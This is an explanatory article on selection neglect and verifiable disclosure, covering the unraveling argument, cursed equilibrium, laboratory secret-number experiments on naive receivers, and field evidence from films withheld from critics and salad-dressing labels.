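# Selection neglect: how people respond to true but selectively disclosed information

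## Why withholding should fail when receivers reason well

Selection neglect is the tendency to treat a selected set of facts as if it were a random sample. It matters wherever one party holds information, wants another to believe something and is not allowed to lie, as in advertising, company reports, newspapers, courtrooms and conversations with chatbots. Economists have studied such situations since the late 1970s, first with mathematical models of how buyers should read a seller's disclosures, and later with experiments on how people do read them.

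*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime than the others, counting both capital costs and fuel. Every figure may be correct, but the customer still does not know which models the salesman left off, or whether a different assumption about fuel prices would have reversed the order.

The salesman is the sender, who holds information and chooses what to disclose, and the customer is the receiver, who must form a belief from it. Their communication counts as verifiable disclosure if the sender may stay silent or choose what to show but cannot state anything false, for instance because the law punishes false advertising. A sender can still mislead under that rule by concealment, which means disclosing less than one could, so that the receiver sees a gap or nothing at all. In an example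 from VoxEU, a restaurant with a hygiene grade of B can say nothing about its grade. The furnace chart is an example of selection, which means choosing which items to disclose from a larger pool, so that the receiver sees a full but unrepresentative message. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, find selection in the work of journalists who pick which events to report about a candidate and of defense lawyers who pick which evidence to present. Selection is harder to notice than concealment, because a diner can see that a grade is missing but nobody can tell from a finished chart what was left off it.

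### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that concealment should fail completely against receivers who reason well. A small game illustrates why. The sender's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the receiver knows these odds. The sender either shows a certificate with the true number or stays silent, and the receiver then guesses the number. The sender wants a high guess, and the receiver wants an accurate one. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, later ran this game in the laboratory.

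If nobody discloses at first, silence carries no information, and the best guess is the average of the five numbers, 3. A sender at 5 gains by showing the certificate, which raises the guess to 5. Once receivers expect the 5s to disclose, silence can come only from 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the best guess about a silent sender drops to 2.5. Now the 4s gain by disclosing. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so the 3s disclose as well. The average of the remaining 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the 2s also disclose. Receivers then take silence to mean 1, and a sender at 1 gets a guess of 1 either way. Economists call this chain unraveling, a term that Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace to a 1978 paper by Viscusi.

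The steps are presented in order only for convenience. In equilibrium, where each side's behavior is a best reply to the other's, senders of two different qualities cannot both prefer silence. The receiver's guess after silence would be an average of their qualities, so the better sender would gain by disclosing. Senders of quality 3 also cannot be the only silent ones, because senders of quality 1 and 2 would stay silent too so that the receiver would guess 3.

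Being vague does not help the sender. Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that might hold anything from zero to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, the box must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Buyers who think this way read every statement as the worst case consistent with it, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the seller may as well disclose everything. Buyers only have to ask who would profit from saying so little, and Grossman stressed that they need no past experience with the seller to reason this way.

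The argument assumes that the sender cannot lie, that disclosing and checking cost nothing, that the sender knows the quality, and that the receiver knows that the sender knows it. Dranove and Jin add several assumptions specific to markets: quality has a single well-defined dimension, buyers are alike and will pay for any improvement, rival sellers do not respond to each other's disclosures, and the distribution of quality is public knowledge. Buyers must also have correct expectations about products whose sellers do not disclose. As Milgrom pointed out, the receiver must also be able to detect that the sender is withholding something, which amounts to being able to verify the sentence "I have reported everything I know."

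### Silence among fully rational people

Some of these assumptions can fail while everybody goes on reasoning correctly, so incomplete disclosure does not by itself prove that receivers are naive.

The simplest reason some senders withhold even when receivers reason well is that disclosure can be costly. Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982), whose work Dranove and Jin review, showed that in this case only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. Suppose that showing the certificate costs the equivalent of 1.2 points. If the 1s and 2s stay silent, receivers rightly guess 1.5. A sender at 2 would net only 0.8 by disclosing, so they stay silent, while a sender at 3 nets 1.8 and discloses. This arrangement is stable even though receivers make no mistakes.

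Withholding can also work when a silent sender may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back news such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. *Certification Design with Common Values* restates Dye's result for sellers of goods: if some sellers do not know their own quality, those who know theirs is low conceal it and pass for uninformed. Suppose that three in eight senders in the five-number game have no certificate, and receivers cannot tell which ones. If the 1s and 2s with certificates stay silent, a silent sender has no certificate with probability 0.6. Senders without certificates average 3 and the silent 1s and 2s average 1.5, so the best guess after silence is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4. A sender with a 2 does better by staying silent, but a sender with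 a 3 does better by disclosing, so the chain of disclosure stops at 3.

Senders may also withhold information because they lack room to disclose all of it. Milgrom analyzed a case in which a salesman has N pieces of data and the buyer can take in only K of them. In equilibrium the salesman reports the K most favorable, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the weakest item shown. Newspapers have limited space and advertisers have limited customer attention, so in those settings an omission is not a sign of bad faith. Dranove and Jin list other reasons for withholding, such as the fear that disclosing a good score today creates an obligation to disclose a worse one later.

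### Adding naivety

A naive receiver draws no inference from silence and takes disclosed evidence at face value. A sophisticated receiver correctly allows for how the sender chose what to disclose. In the five-number game, with every sender informed again and disclosure free, a naive receiver who meets silence guesses 3. A sophisticated one guesses *m*, the true average quality of the senders who stay silent. Let the average guess lie between the two:

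guess after silence = *w* × 3 + (1 − *w*) × *m*

The weight *w*, which ranges from 0 to 1, can represent either the share of receivers who are completely naive or how naive each receiver is. The distinction doesn't matter to a sender who cares only about the average guess.

Now suppose senders choose whichever of silence or disclosure earns the higher guess, and *w* is 0.6. If the 1s and 2s stay silent, *m* is 1.5 and the guess is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4. A sender at 2 stays silent because 2.4 is higher than the 2 that disclosure would earn, while a sender at 3 does better by disclosing. No other pattern is stable. If only the 1s were silent, the guess would be 2.2, and the 2s would go silent too. If the 1s, 2s and 3s were all silent, the guess would be 2.6, and the 3s would disclose. The response gap, which is the receiver's guess minus the best guess given how senders actually behaved,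 is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9.

| *w* | Who stays silent | Guess after silence | Best guess | Response gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1 and 2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 and 2 | 2.85 | 1.5 | 1.35 |

At *w* = 0, withholding unravels completely. At *w* = 0.3, senders disclose just as much, but receivers who encounter silence guess well above the truth, so receivers can be fairly naive even when the disclosure rate is high. When *w* is between one third and one half, the 2s may either stay silent or disclose, and either pattern is stable if receivers expect it. Senders at 3 and above disclose at every weight short of 1, because silence always earns them less than 3.

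Receivers also guess 2.4 in the game with uninformed senders, where that guess is exactly right. Here it is 0.9 too high. Someone who saw only that certificates below 3 never appear, and that receivers guess 2.4 when a sender is silent, could not tell which of the two games this was. To tell them apart, one would need to know the silent senders' true quality. An experimenter knows it from having assigned the numbers, but a field researcher has to find it out.

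### Cursed equilibrium

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) gives a more general, game-theoretic account of the same mistake. It describes players who correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The name comes from the winner's curse, in which bidders overpay at auctions because they forget that winning means everyone else's estimate was probably lower. A parameter χ (chi), between 0 and 1, measures the error as the probability a player assigns to the others acting the same way whatever they know.

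In the example with *w* = 0.6, two in five senders are silent. A receiver with χ = 0.6 knows this but thinks it 60 percent likely that silence is equally common at every quality. Using Bayes' rule, the receiver assigns a probability of 0.32 each to qualities 1 and 2 and 0.12 each to 3, 4 and 5, which gives an average of 2.4. The correct probabilities are one half each for 1 and 2 and zero for the rest. In general, the cursed guess after silence is χ times the prior average plus (1 − χ) times the true average of the silent senders, so χ and *w* are the same number.

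Eyster and Rabin derive that formula for politicians who will not lie about past indiscretions but may decline to discuss them. The politician's age at the last indiscretion is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and the politician wants voters to estimate it as low as possible. Politicians below a cutoff of 1/(1 + χ) reveal the truth, so everyone does when χ is 0 and only the lower half does when χ is 1. The game doesn't quite fit Eyster and Rabin's definition of cursed equilibrium, which requires a player to have the same options whatever the player knows. If politicians cannot lie, what they can say depends on the truth. Eyster and Rabin handle this by assuming that voters fully believe a disclosed number and misinterpret only silence.

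Eyster and Rabin drew evidence from an auction experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989). Sellers held objects worth between 1 and 125 cents to the bidders and could reveal or conceal the value but not misstate it. They concealed the value of 85 of the 240 objects. Those objects were worth 31 cents on average and sold for an average of 39 cents. Among experienced subjects, the average value was 23 cents and the average price was 27 cents. Bidders treated concealment as bad news, but not as bad as it was. The gap between price and value is at best a rough measure of naivety because, as Eyster and Rabin acknowledge, people overbid in auctions of this type even when there is nothing to infer from anyone's behavior.

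They also suspected that people are less cursed about actions they have watched than about actions they must imagine. Cohen and Li (2022) built a version of the theory on that idea, in which players neglect information from hypothetical events but make inferences from observed ones. A receiver in a disclosure game observes the silence before guessing, so on a literal reading the receiver should do better than the formula with *w* allows. If experiments still find large response gaps, that would favor the older version.

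### Why sophisticated beliefs average out to the prior

Before any message arrives, the receiver's best guess in the five-number game is 3. Economists call this starting belief the prior. A sophisticated receiver's guesses after each possible message, weighted by how often that message comes, must also average 3. If they averaged more, the receiver could expect the message to raise the guess and should have raised it already. In symbols, E[E[θ|*x*]] = E[θ], where θ is quality and *x* is whatever the receiver learns.

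Milgrom proved unraveling from the identity that receivers' guesses equal true quality on average. Any sender can disclose, so in equilibrium no sender accepts a guess below their true quality. If even one sender received a guess above it, guesses would exceed true quality on average, which contradicts the identity. Every guess must therefore be exactly right.

The identity holds even when unraveling fails. In the game with uninformed senders, silence occurs five times in eight and leads the receiver to guess 2.4, while the numbers 3, 4 and 5 each appear one time in eight. The average guess is still 3, but the guesses are less precise. Their squared error averages 1.15, against 0.75 if every informed sender disclosed. Withholding can also change decisions. Suppose a buyer buys whenever the expected quality is at least 2.3. If all informed senders disclosed, this buyer would turn down the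 1s and 2s, a quarter of all sellers. When those sellers stay silent, the buyer expects a quality of 2.4 from silence and so buys every time. A sender can therefore gain from selective truth even when receivers are perfectly rational and their average belief is unchanged.

The protection also depends on whose expectations we use. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own prior. A salesman who sincerely has a higher opinion of the furnace than the customer does will expect honest evidence to help the sale.

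Naive receivers have no such protection. When *w* is 0.6, two senders in five stay silent and get a guess of 2.4, while the other three get their true 3, 4 and 5. The average guess is then 3.36, though the average quality is 3 and no sender has said anything false. Concealment can raise the average guess only to 3.6, even when *w* is 1, because a receiver who ignores silence stays at the prior, but selection can move a belief well past the prior. If a product has ten honest reviews, each equally likely to have any rating from one to five stars, the chance that at least one has five stars is about 89 percent. A customer who takes that review for a random draw will think highly of an average product.

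## The secret-number game: receivers who guess too high when nothing is disclosed

If disclosure is free and every sender is informed, receivers in the five-number game should guess 1 when a sender discloses nothing, and every sender whose number is above 1 should disclose it. Jin and colleagues tested this with 324 people, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. A computer drew the numbers, so the experimenters could measure the response gap directly.

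Each session ran for 45 rounds. In every round the computer paired participants anonymously and at random, and showed the sender a "secret number" from 1 to 5. The sender clicked either "report" or "skip". After a report, the receiver saw "The number I received is", followed by the true number. After a skip, the message area stayed blank. Everyone knew that senders had only these two options, so a receiver who saw a blank knew that the sender had chosen silence and could not attribute it to a missing certificate or the cost of disclosing. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half.

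Both players earned points, which the experimenters later exchanged for dollars. If the secret number is *b* and the guess is *a*, the payoffs are:

receiver's points = 110 − 20 × |*b* − *a*|¹·⁴

sender's points = 110 − 20 × |5 − *a*|¹·⁴

A receiver who guessed correctly earned 110 points, one who was off by 1 earned 90, and one who was off by 2 earned 57. A sender earned 110 points from a guess of 5, 57 from a guess of 3 and 17 from a guess of 2, and lost 29 points if the receiver guessed 1. A table on the screen listed every combination, so participants did not need the formulas.

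The sessions differed in feedback and in how roles were assigned. In one treatment, 114 people kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after any round. Another 120 also got no feedback, but the computer assigned their roles anew each round. The remaining 90 were also assigned roles anew each round, and after every round they saw the true number, the sender's choice, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

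### How far disclosure unraveled

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s disclosed | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 2s disclosed | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| 3s disclosed | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| 4s disclosed | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| 5s disclosed | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average of withheld numbers | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
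| Response gap | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Disclosure unraveled most of the way, but senders with a 2 disclosed it only 44.5 percent of the time across all sessions. Receivers treated silence as bad news, guessing well below the prior average of 3, but they still guessed too high.

If naivety accounts for the whole gap, the naivety weight *w* from the previous section is about 0.40 for the guesses in both treatments without feedback and 0.16 with feedback. At 0.40, the model allows either disclosure or silence only for senders whose number is 2, and senders behaved roughly as it predicts. A sender with a 2 who stayed silent could expect a guess of 2.24 or 2.28 without feedback, which was better than disclosing, but only 1.90 with feedback, which was worse.

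The gap in the table slightly understates the error, because the payoff formula made it most profitable to guess a little below the average of the withheld numbers. Jin and colleagues calculate that, with fixed roles, the most profitable guess was about 1.62, while the withheld numbers averaged 1.73.

Jin and colleagues found a similar result at New York University, where they ran the version with changing roles and no feedback on 212 people. After silence, receivers guessed 2.08 on average, while the true average was 1.63. The gap of 0.45 is close to the 0.48 at Harvard.

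A further 84 people at Harvard played with secret numbers from 1 to 10. Senders disclosed 41 percent of the 3s, 71 percent of the 4s, 84 percent of the 5s and almost all of the numbers above 6. When senders disclosed nothing, receivers guessed 3.42 on average, while the true average was 2.62. This gap of 0.80 points is larger than before, but the scale is also longer. With a prior average of 5.5, the gap implies a *w* of about 0.28, so the wider range of numbers did not make receivers more naive.

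### Who makes the mistake

Incomplete disclosure could also be the senders' fault. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, note that researchers have suggested that senders do not follow the chain of reasoning far enough to see that they should disclose. In an earlier experiment by the same three economists, a computer played the receiver, so no receiver could be naive, and disclosure was still incomplete.

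Jin and colleagues therefore asked participants after the last round what they thought players in the other role had done. Senders without feedback estimated that receivers guessed 2.27 on average when nothing was disclosed if roles were fixed, and 2.14 if roles changed, close to the actual averages of 2.24 and 2.28. In more than 85 percent of decisions, senders acted on these beliefs by disclosing numbers above the guess they expected and withholding numbers below it. On average, then, they withheld middling numbers because they correctly expected to gain by it.

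Receivers were less accurate. With fixed roles, they thought senders disclosed 27 percent of 2s, when the true figure was 42 percent, and they also greatly underestimated the rate for 3s. A receiver who underestimates how often senders disclose middling numbers will overestimate how often a blank conceals one. Suppose a receiver knows all the fixed-role disclosure rates except the one for 3s, and thinks senders disclose only half of the 3s instead of 82 percent. By Bayes' rule, this mistake raises the receiver's estimate of the average number behind a blank from 1.7 to 1.9.

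In the treatments where people switched roles, participants as a group exploited receivers' naivety when they were senders, but were naive themselves when they were receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder because it requires hypothetical thinking. A sender sees the number and considers how much they would earn by not disclosing it, while a receiver who is shown no number has to work out what senders would have done with each of the five possible numbers.

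Carelessness explains only part of the gap. Some receivers guessed wrong even when the number was disclosed. With fixed roles, the average guess after a disclosed 5 was 4.71. Jin and colleagues used such errors to estimate how often receivers guess at random or guess high out of kindness to the sender. They excluded the few receivers who got more than three quarters of the disclosed numbers wrong. Of the rest, they classed 11 percent as random guessers when roles were fixed and 8 percent when roles changed and receivers got no feedback. They attributed about 4 percent of decisions to kindness. Random guesses average 3, so if 11 percent of receivers guessed at random, the average guess after silence would rise by less than 0.2, well short of the observed gap of 0.5.

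A small follow-up in New York also counts against kindness as the main cause. Jin and colleagues had 26 people guess a withheld number from an earlier round when no sender's pay depended on the answer. If people had been guessing high to help senders, their guesses should have fallen, but they rose by 0.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few people.

The average *w* doesn't show whether everyone is somewhat naive or only some people are. When Jin and colleagues estimated naivety person by person, most estimates fell close to one extreme or the other. People whose guesses looked naive also tended to state naive beliefs, with a correlation of 0.32 overall and 0.52 with fixed roles. The individual estimates are rough, because receivers could guess only in half steps and many different beliefs lead to the same guess. For the fixed-role group as a whole, the data fit any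 degree of naivety between 4 and 59 percent. Still, the average guess of about 2.25 probably combines the guesses of two rather different kinds of receiver.

One weakness in this evidence is that nobody was paid for stating beliefs accurately. Montero and Sheth fixed this in *Naivety about hidden information*, an experiment with 303 people at the University of Nottingham, by asking about beliefs every five rounds and paying for accuracy. Each sender faced two receivers, roles were fixed, and there was no feedback. Receivers' stated beliefs implied an average withheld number of 2.15, their guesses averaged 2.22, and the true average was 1.92. Receivers' beliefs therefore accounted for about three quarters of the 0.30 gap between their guesses and the true average. The rest may reflect caution, since a guess nearer the middle is safer, or concern for the sender's earnings.

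Montero and Sheth found more fault with senders than Jin and colleagues had. In Nottingham, about a third of senders whose number was 3 stayed silent, although the guess after silence was only about 2.2 and they would have gained by disclosing. This mistake also made receivers look more accurate. Guesses after silence were nearly the same as at Harvard, but more of the withheld numbers were 3s, so the true numbers were closer to the guesses on average. The smaller gap between guesses and true numbers in Nottingham therefore doesn't show that receivers there were more skeptical.

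### Stakes, statistics, advice and context

Paying receivers ten times as much did not significantly reduce their losses, although it should have if they guess too high because thinking is tiresome. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues gave people in the fixed-role treatment one more decision at this higher rate, against a computer that repeated a choice from a randomly drawn earlier round. The 57 receivers lost 9.3 percent of the best payoff they could have expected, compared with 10.5 percent at the usual stakes. Senders' losses fell from 5.5 percent to 3.4 percent.

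People in the two treatments with changing roles received statistics instead. They saw how often senders in their session had disclosed and withheld each number, which was enough to calculate the average withheld number exactly. They then played five more rounds. Among those without earlier feedback, the average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17, while the average withheld number was about 1.6. Among those who had received feedback all along, the average guess went from 1.43 to 1.61. Neither change was statistically significant.

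This result suggests that misjudging how often senders disclosed middling numbers does not fully explain why receivers guessed too high. If it did, a table with the right frequencies should have brought their guesses down. Perhaps receivers did not know how to turn the frequencies into a guess. They had to ignore the disclosed cases and average over the rest, and nobody told them to do this.

Montero and Sheth found that neither discussion between receivers nor a realistic setting made a significant difference to guesses. In one treatment, they let the two receivers chat for up to a minute before each guessed separately. In another, they replaced the abstract labels with a restaurant owner who could display or withhold a food hygiene rating, and they included a mock rating card.

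| | Guess after silence | True average | Response gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.26 | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Chat between receivers | 2.23 | 1.96 | 0.27 |
| Restaurant setting | 2.19 | 1.82 | 0.37 |

Talking helped so little partly because receivers rarely discussed why a sender might have stayed silent. Of the 2,302 chat messages they sent, only 70 gave a reason for the silence, such as that the number was probably low. Most of the relevant messages were only about what each person was going to guess. Pairs who exchanged more messages giving such reasons guessed lower, though the link was only marginally significant. Receivers also could not check whether a partner's reasoning was right, because they never learned the withheld number.

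In the restaurant setting, senders expected receivers to guess 1.89 on average after silence, compared with 2.29 in the baseline, but they disclosed no more often. Receivers did not become as skeptical as senders expected.

### Hiding one number and showing another

In the original game, a receiver sees either a number or a blank, never both at once. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, suspected that receivers would see the sender's motives more easily if they could compare the two directly. If a firm reports its results for New York but not for Boston, for example, people are likely to wonder why it left Boston out. They drew this idea from experiments in which people reason better about hypothetical cases when the presentation draws attention to each one.

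In the experiment, 120 students at the University of Maryland played 50 rounds without feedback. Half played the usual game. The other half played a version in which the computer drew two independent numbers from 1 to 5, and the sender could disclose both, one or neither. The receiver guessed each number separately, and one of the two guesses, chosen at random, determined the payoffs. In equilibrium, if a sender disclosed only one number, the other had to be a 1.

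In this version, senders disclosed 33.4 percent of their 1s and 2s, up from 16.5 percent, and 65 percent of all numbers, up from 57 percent. In more than a third of rounds, they showed only one of their two numbers, and the hidden number was almost never higher than the one shown. Senders expected receivers to be more suspicious when one number was hidden than when both were. When Farina and Leccese paid them for accurate predictions, they predicted an average guess of 1.75 for a number hidden beside a disclosed one, against 1.97 when both were hidden.

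Receivers' average guess for a withheld number was higher in the two-number game (2.58) than in the one-number game (2.25). When a sender showed one number and hid the other, receivers guessed about 2.6 for the hidden one, whose true average was 1.83. This gap of almost 0.8 was larger than any in the one-number experiments with numbers from 1 to 5. Receivers also thought it fairly likely that the hidden number was better than the one shown. They seem to have treated the two numbers as separate draws, ignoring that the sender had chosen which one to show.

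Receivers can miss the meaning of an omission even when the message contains the evidence for it. The higher disclosure rate came entirely from senders who overestimated how well receivers would interpret omissions. These senders disclosed low numbers more often than was good for their earnings. With feedback, they might have learned this and gone back to hiding low numbers, but Farina and Leccese did not test that.

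### What feedback corrects

Of the interventions in these experiments, only feedback after every round nearly eliminated the error. The response gaps below come from the averages Jin and colleagues report for each third of the session.

| | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
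| Changing roles, feedback | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

Guesses in the feedback treatment fell from 2.19 in the first fifteen rounds to 1.50 in the last fifteen, when the withheld numbers averaged 1.46. Senders responded to the growing skepticism, and by the last five rounds they disclosed every 3 and two thirds of the 2s. Since the treatment with changing roles and no feedback was otherwise identical, the improvement must come mainly from the feedback and not from practice in both roles.

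Receivers appear to have learned from their own losses. Those who had guessed too high and then saw the true number lowered their guess by about 0.6 the next time the sender stayed silent. With fixed roles and no feedback, receivers who had guessed too high lowered theirs by only 0.2, partly because unusually high guesses tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

It is less clear whether receivers learned why senders who disclose nothing tend to have low numbers. At the end of the feedback treatment, they still thought that senders disclosed only 32 percent of the 2s, when the true rate was 50 percent. They may have picked up a rule of thumb to guess low when they see a blank, which may not carry over to new situations. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper (2018) in which people had trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers to a different range.

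Learning also helps explain why disclosure came much closer to unraveling in the early auction experiments than in these experiments. In the auctions of Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, experienced subjects overpaid for concealed objects by about half as much as subjects did overall. King and Wallin (1991) studied disclosure by sellers of assets. According to Farina and Leccese, buyers in both experiments were not skeptical enough at first, but this error tended to disappear as they learned. King and Wallin also ran a version in which the seller might have no information to disclose, and the results broadly agreed with Dye's theory.

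The auctions also differed from the secret-number game in that several buyers competed for each object, and the experimenters observed a price, which depends on bidding tactics as well as beliefs. Jin and colleagues chose a simple guess for this reason. But competition probably did not make the buyers look wiser. The least skeptical bidder tends to bid highest and win, which should raise the price of a concealed object. Experience is a better explanation, because errors decline in the same way in the secret-number game when players see their mistakes.

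Many real purchases offer no such lessons. As Jin and colleagues point out, a shopper soon finds out whether a cereal is crunchy, but a diner may never learn how clean the kitchen was. People also buy houses and cars too rarely to get much practice.

Feedback can fail to correct mistakes even when it arrives every round. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) studied senders who had to disclose a number from 1 to 10 but could choose how hard to make it to read. They could show the number itself or up to 20 numbers that added up to it. By the logic of unraveling, if receivers assume the worst about a complicated report, all senders except those with the lowest number should report simply. Senders should then have used five numbers or fewer at least 90 percent of the time, but they did so less than half the time, even in the second half of the session.

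Most of the other reports contained 15 numbers or more. Senders with low secret numbers came to prefer these long sums, while senders with high numbers kept their reports simple. Those in between used long sums about a third of the time. Using long sums was profitable because receivers guessed too high when the secret number was low or middling, and they kept doing so even though they saw the answer after every round.

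The cause was different from the one in the original game. A model with naive receivers fitted the guesses well, but so did a model in which receivers overrated their arithmetic. To choose between them, Jin and colleagues asked receivers about the senders and about their own arithmetic. Receivers understood well enough which senders sent complicated reports, but they were too confident that they could add up the numbers correctly. Jin and colleagues suggest that this overconfidence is why feedback did not help. Other research has found that people are slow to accept bad news about their abilities, so receivers who keep getting sums wrong may still trust their answers.

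## Firms that keep quiet: films, food labels, hygiene grades and fund advertising

In the secret-number game, senders' only reason to stay silent was the hope of a higher guess. Real firms may also stay silent to save the cost of disclosing or to avoid a price war with a similar rival. Customers who overrate a silent firm may never have noticed its silence, which is a different mistake from noticing it and drawing no conclusion. Jin and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment because researchers can seldom separate these explanations with field data.

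### Films that critics could not see in advance

Film studios usually show a film to critics before its release, so that reviews are out by opening day. Releasing a film without showing it to critics first is called cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied American releases from 2000 to 2009 in *To Review or Not to Review* (2012) and a companion paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013). Of the 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 theaters, studios kept 163 from critics. The economists measured quality with Metacritic, a website that averages more than 30 critics' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Those 163 films averaged 30, against 47 for the whole sample, according to Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012).

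Expense cannot explain why studios withhold films from critics. In an earlier version of *To Review or Not to Review*, the median production budget was $35 million, while a screening for critics cost thousands of dollars. Studios also knew how good the withheld films were, because they almost always show films to test audiences. Greg Basser, who ran the film company Village Roadshow Entertainment Group, told the economists that critics who see a bad film can only "say something which may prevent someone from going to the movie". Studios are also unlikely to withhold films to soften price competition, since theaters charge much the same for every film.

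If filmgoers interpreted silence correctly, they would expect an unscreened film to be about as good as the average unscreened film. Silence would then help the worst of these films and hurt the better ones, and studios would gain roughly nothing overall. Brown and colleagues tested this by regressing the logarithm of each film's revenue on its critics' rating, whether the studio had screened it, and many other features, such as the number of theaters, production and advertising budgets, stars and genre. At the same rating, unscreened films earned about 20 percent more on the opening weekend and about 30 percent more over their whole American run.

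That regression still compares some terrible horror films with blockbusters that no studio would withhold from critics. Brown and colleagues therefore used 23 features to estimate each film's chance of opening cold, and matched each unscreened film with the screened film whose estimated chance was closest. They compared 138 unscreened films with 76 screened ones this way and estimated the gain from opening cold at about 50 percent. Two other matching methods that used more of the screened films gave estimates of about 40 percent.

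Matching cannot prove that silence caused the gain. Studios presumably hide the films that stand to benefit most, and they never hid a highly rated one, so the estimates apply only to bad films. The gain comes almost entirely from the later part of the decade. For 2000–2005, when studios hid only 43 of the 778 films in the regression, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Critics' ratings of unscreened films were available by the Monday after opening, yet the films kept their advantage. The economists examined later revenue separately in the earlier version of the paper, which used 856 films and found a gain of about 15 percent. Among films with equally good opening weekends, unscreened ones earned slightly less afterwards, but the difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero. Later revenue depended strongly on the first weekend, so perhaps people who had not read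 the reviews took a strong opening as a sign of quality. The economists found no gain in Britain, Mexico or American video rentals, where films arrived after the American reviews. In the larger sample, the gain abroad was smaller than in the United States.

### Estimating how far filmgoers think

Brown and colleagues used revenue to measure filmgoers' reasoning with a cognitive hierarchy model, which sorts people by how many steps of the unraveling argument they take. They ranked films by quality from 0 to 100. A filmgoer who takes no steps ignores silence and expects an unscreened film to be average, at 50. One who takes one step realizes that studios would hide anything below 50, and so expects 25. One who takes two steps thinks other filmgoers are a mixture of these types and expects about 17. The model's only parameter for filmgoers is the average number of steps, which Brown and colleagues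 estimated by finding the value that best fitted the revenues. They estimated a separate average for studios from the decisions to screen or hide each film.

| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of films unscreened | 6% | 18% |
| Estimated gain on opening weekend | 6% | 30% |
| Gain predicted if filmgoers reason fully | −10% | −8% |
| Gain predicted by cognitive hierarchy model | 11% | 18% |
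| Filmgoers' average number of steps | 1.6 | 0 |
| Quality that filmgoers expect | 25 | 50 |
| True average quality of unscreened films | 13 | 24 |

These expectations correspond to a naivety weight *w* of about 0.3 in the first period and 1 in the second. The estimate of 1.6 steps is similar to those from laboratory games, generally between 1 and 2.5, but its standard error is 9.9, so the data hardly constrain it. The model also attributes the whole unexplained gain to a mistake about quality, so it would count the gain as naivety even if the cause were something else.

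Studios seem to have overestimated how well filmgoers reason. Their decisions in 2000–2005 fit the belief that filmgoers reason almost without limit. They hid more films later, perhaps after seeing that hidden films did well. Oddly, filmgoers' estimated reasoning got worse over the same decade. Brown and colleagues suggest, but cannot show, that this happened because new and inexperienced filmgoers keep entering the market; people aged 12 to 24 buy a third of tickets.

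The evidence counts against three rival explanations. The gain is about the same when ratings from users of the film website IMDb replace those of critics, so it probably doesn't arise because critics punish studios by underrating films they hadn't seen in advance, or because ordinary filmgoers enjoy films that critics dislike. Unusually good trailers for awful films are also an unlikely explanation, because studios should then have profited from advertising unscreened films heavily, and heavy advertising went with lower revenue for these films. People who saw unscreened films also seem to have expected something better, since they rated them about half a point lower, out of ten, than screened films of similar quality.

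Inattention is harder to rule out. People who never read reviews are equally uninformed about every film, so their inattention doesn't explain why unscreened films in particular earned more. But someone who reads reviews when they appear, and doesn't notice when they are missing, would buy the same tickets as someone who notices and infers nothing, so researchers cannot distinguish the two using box-office revenue.

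### Fat in salad dressing

*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses label information and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which required nutrition labels on most American foods. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not, so disclosure had partly unraveled. The law revealed the fat content of the unlabeled dressings, which still varied widely. Sales of the fattest of them fell significantly once labels were required.

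Sales of the fattest dressings could have fallen whether shoppers had been naive or sophisticated about missing labels. Suppose that the silent firms in the five-number game are the 1s and 2s. Sophisticated buyers expect a quality of 1.5 from each. When a law forces disclosure, they think less of the 1s and more of the 2s. Naive buyers who had guessed 2.4 would think less of both. Better evidence of naivety would therefore be a fall in sales across the whole group that had gone without labels.

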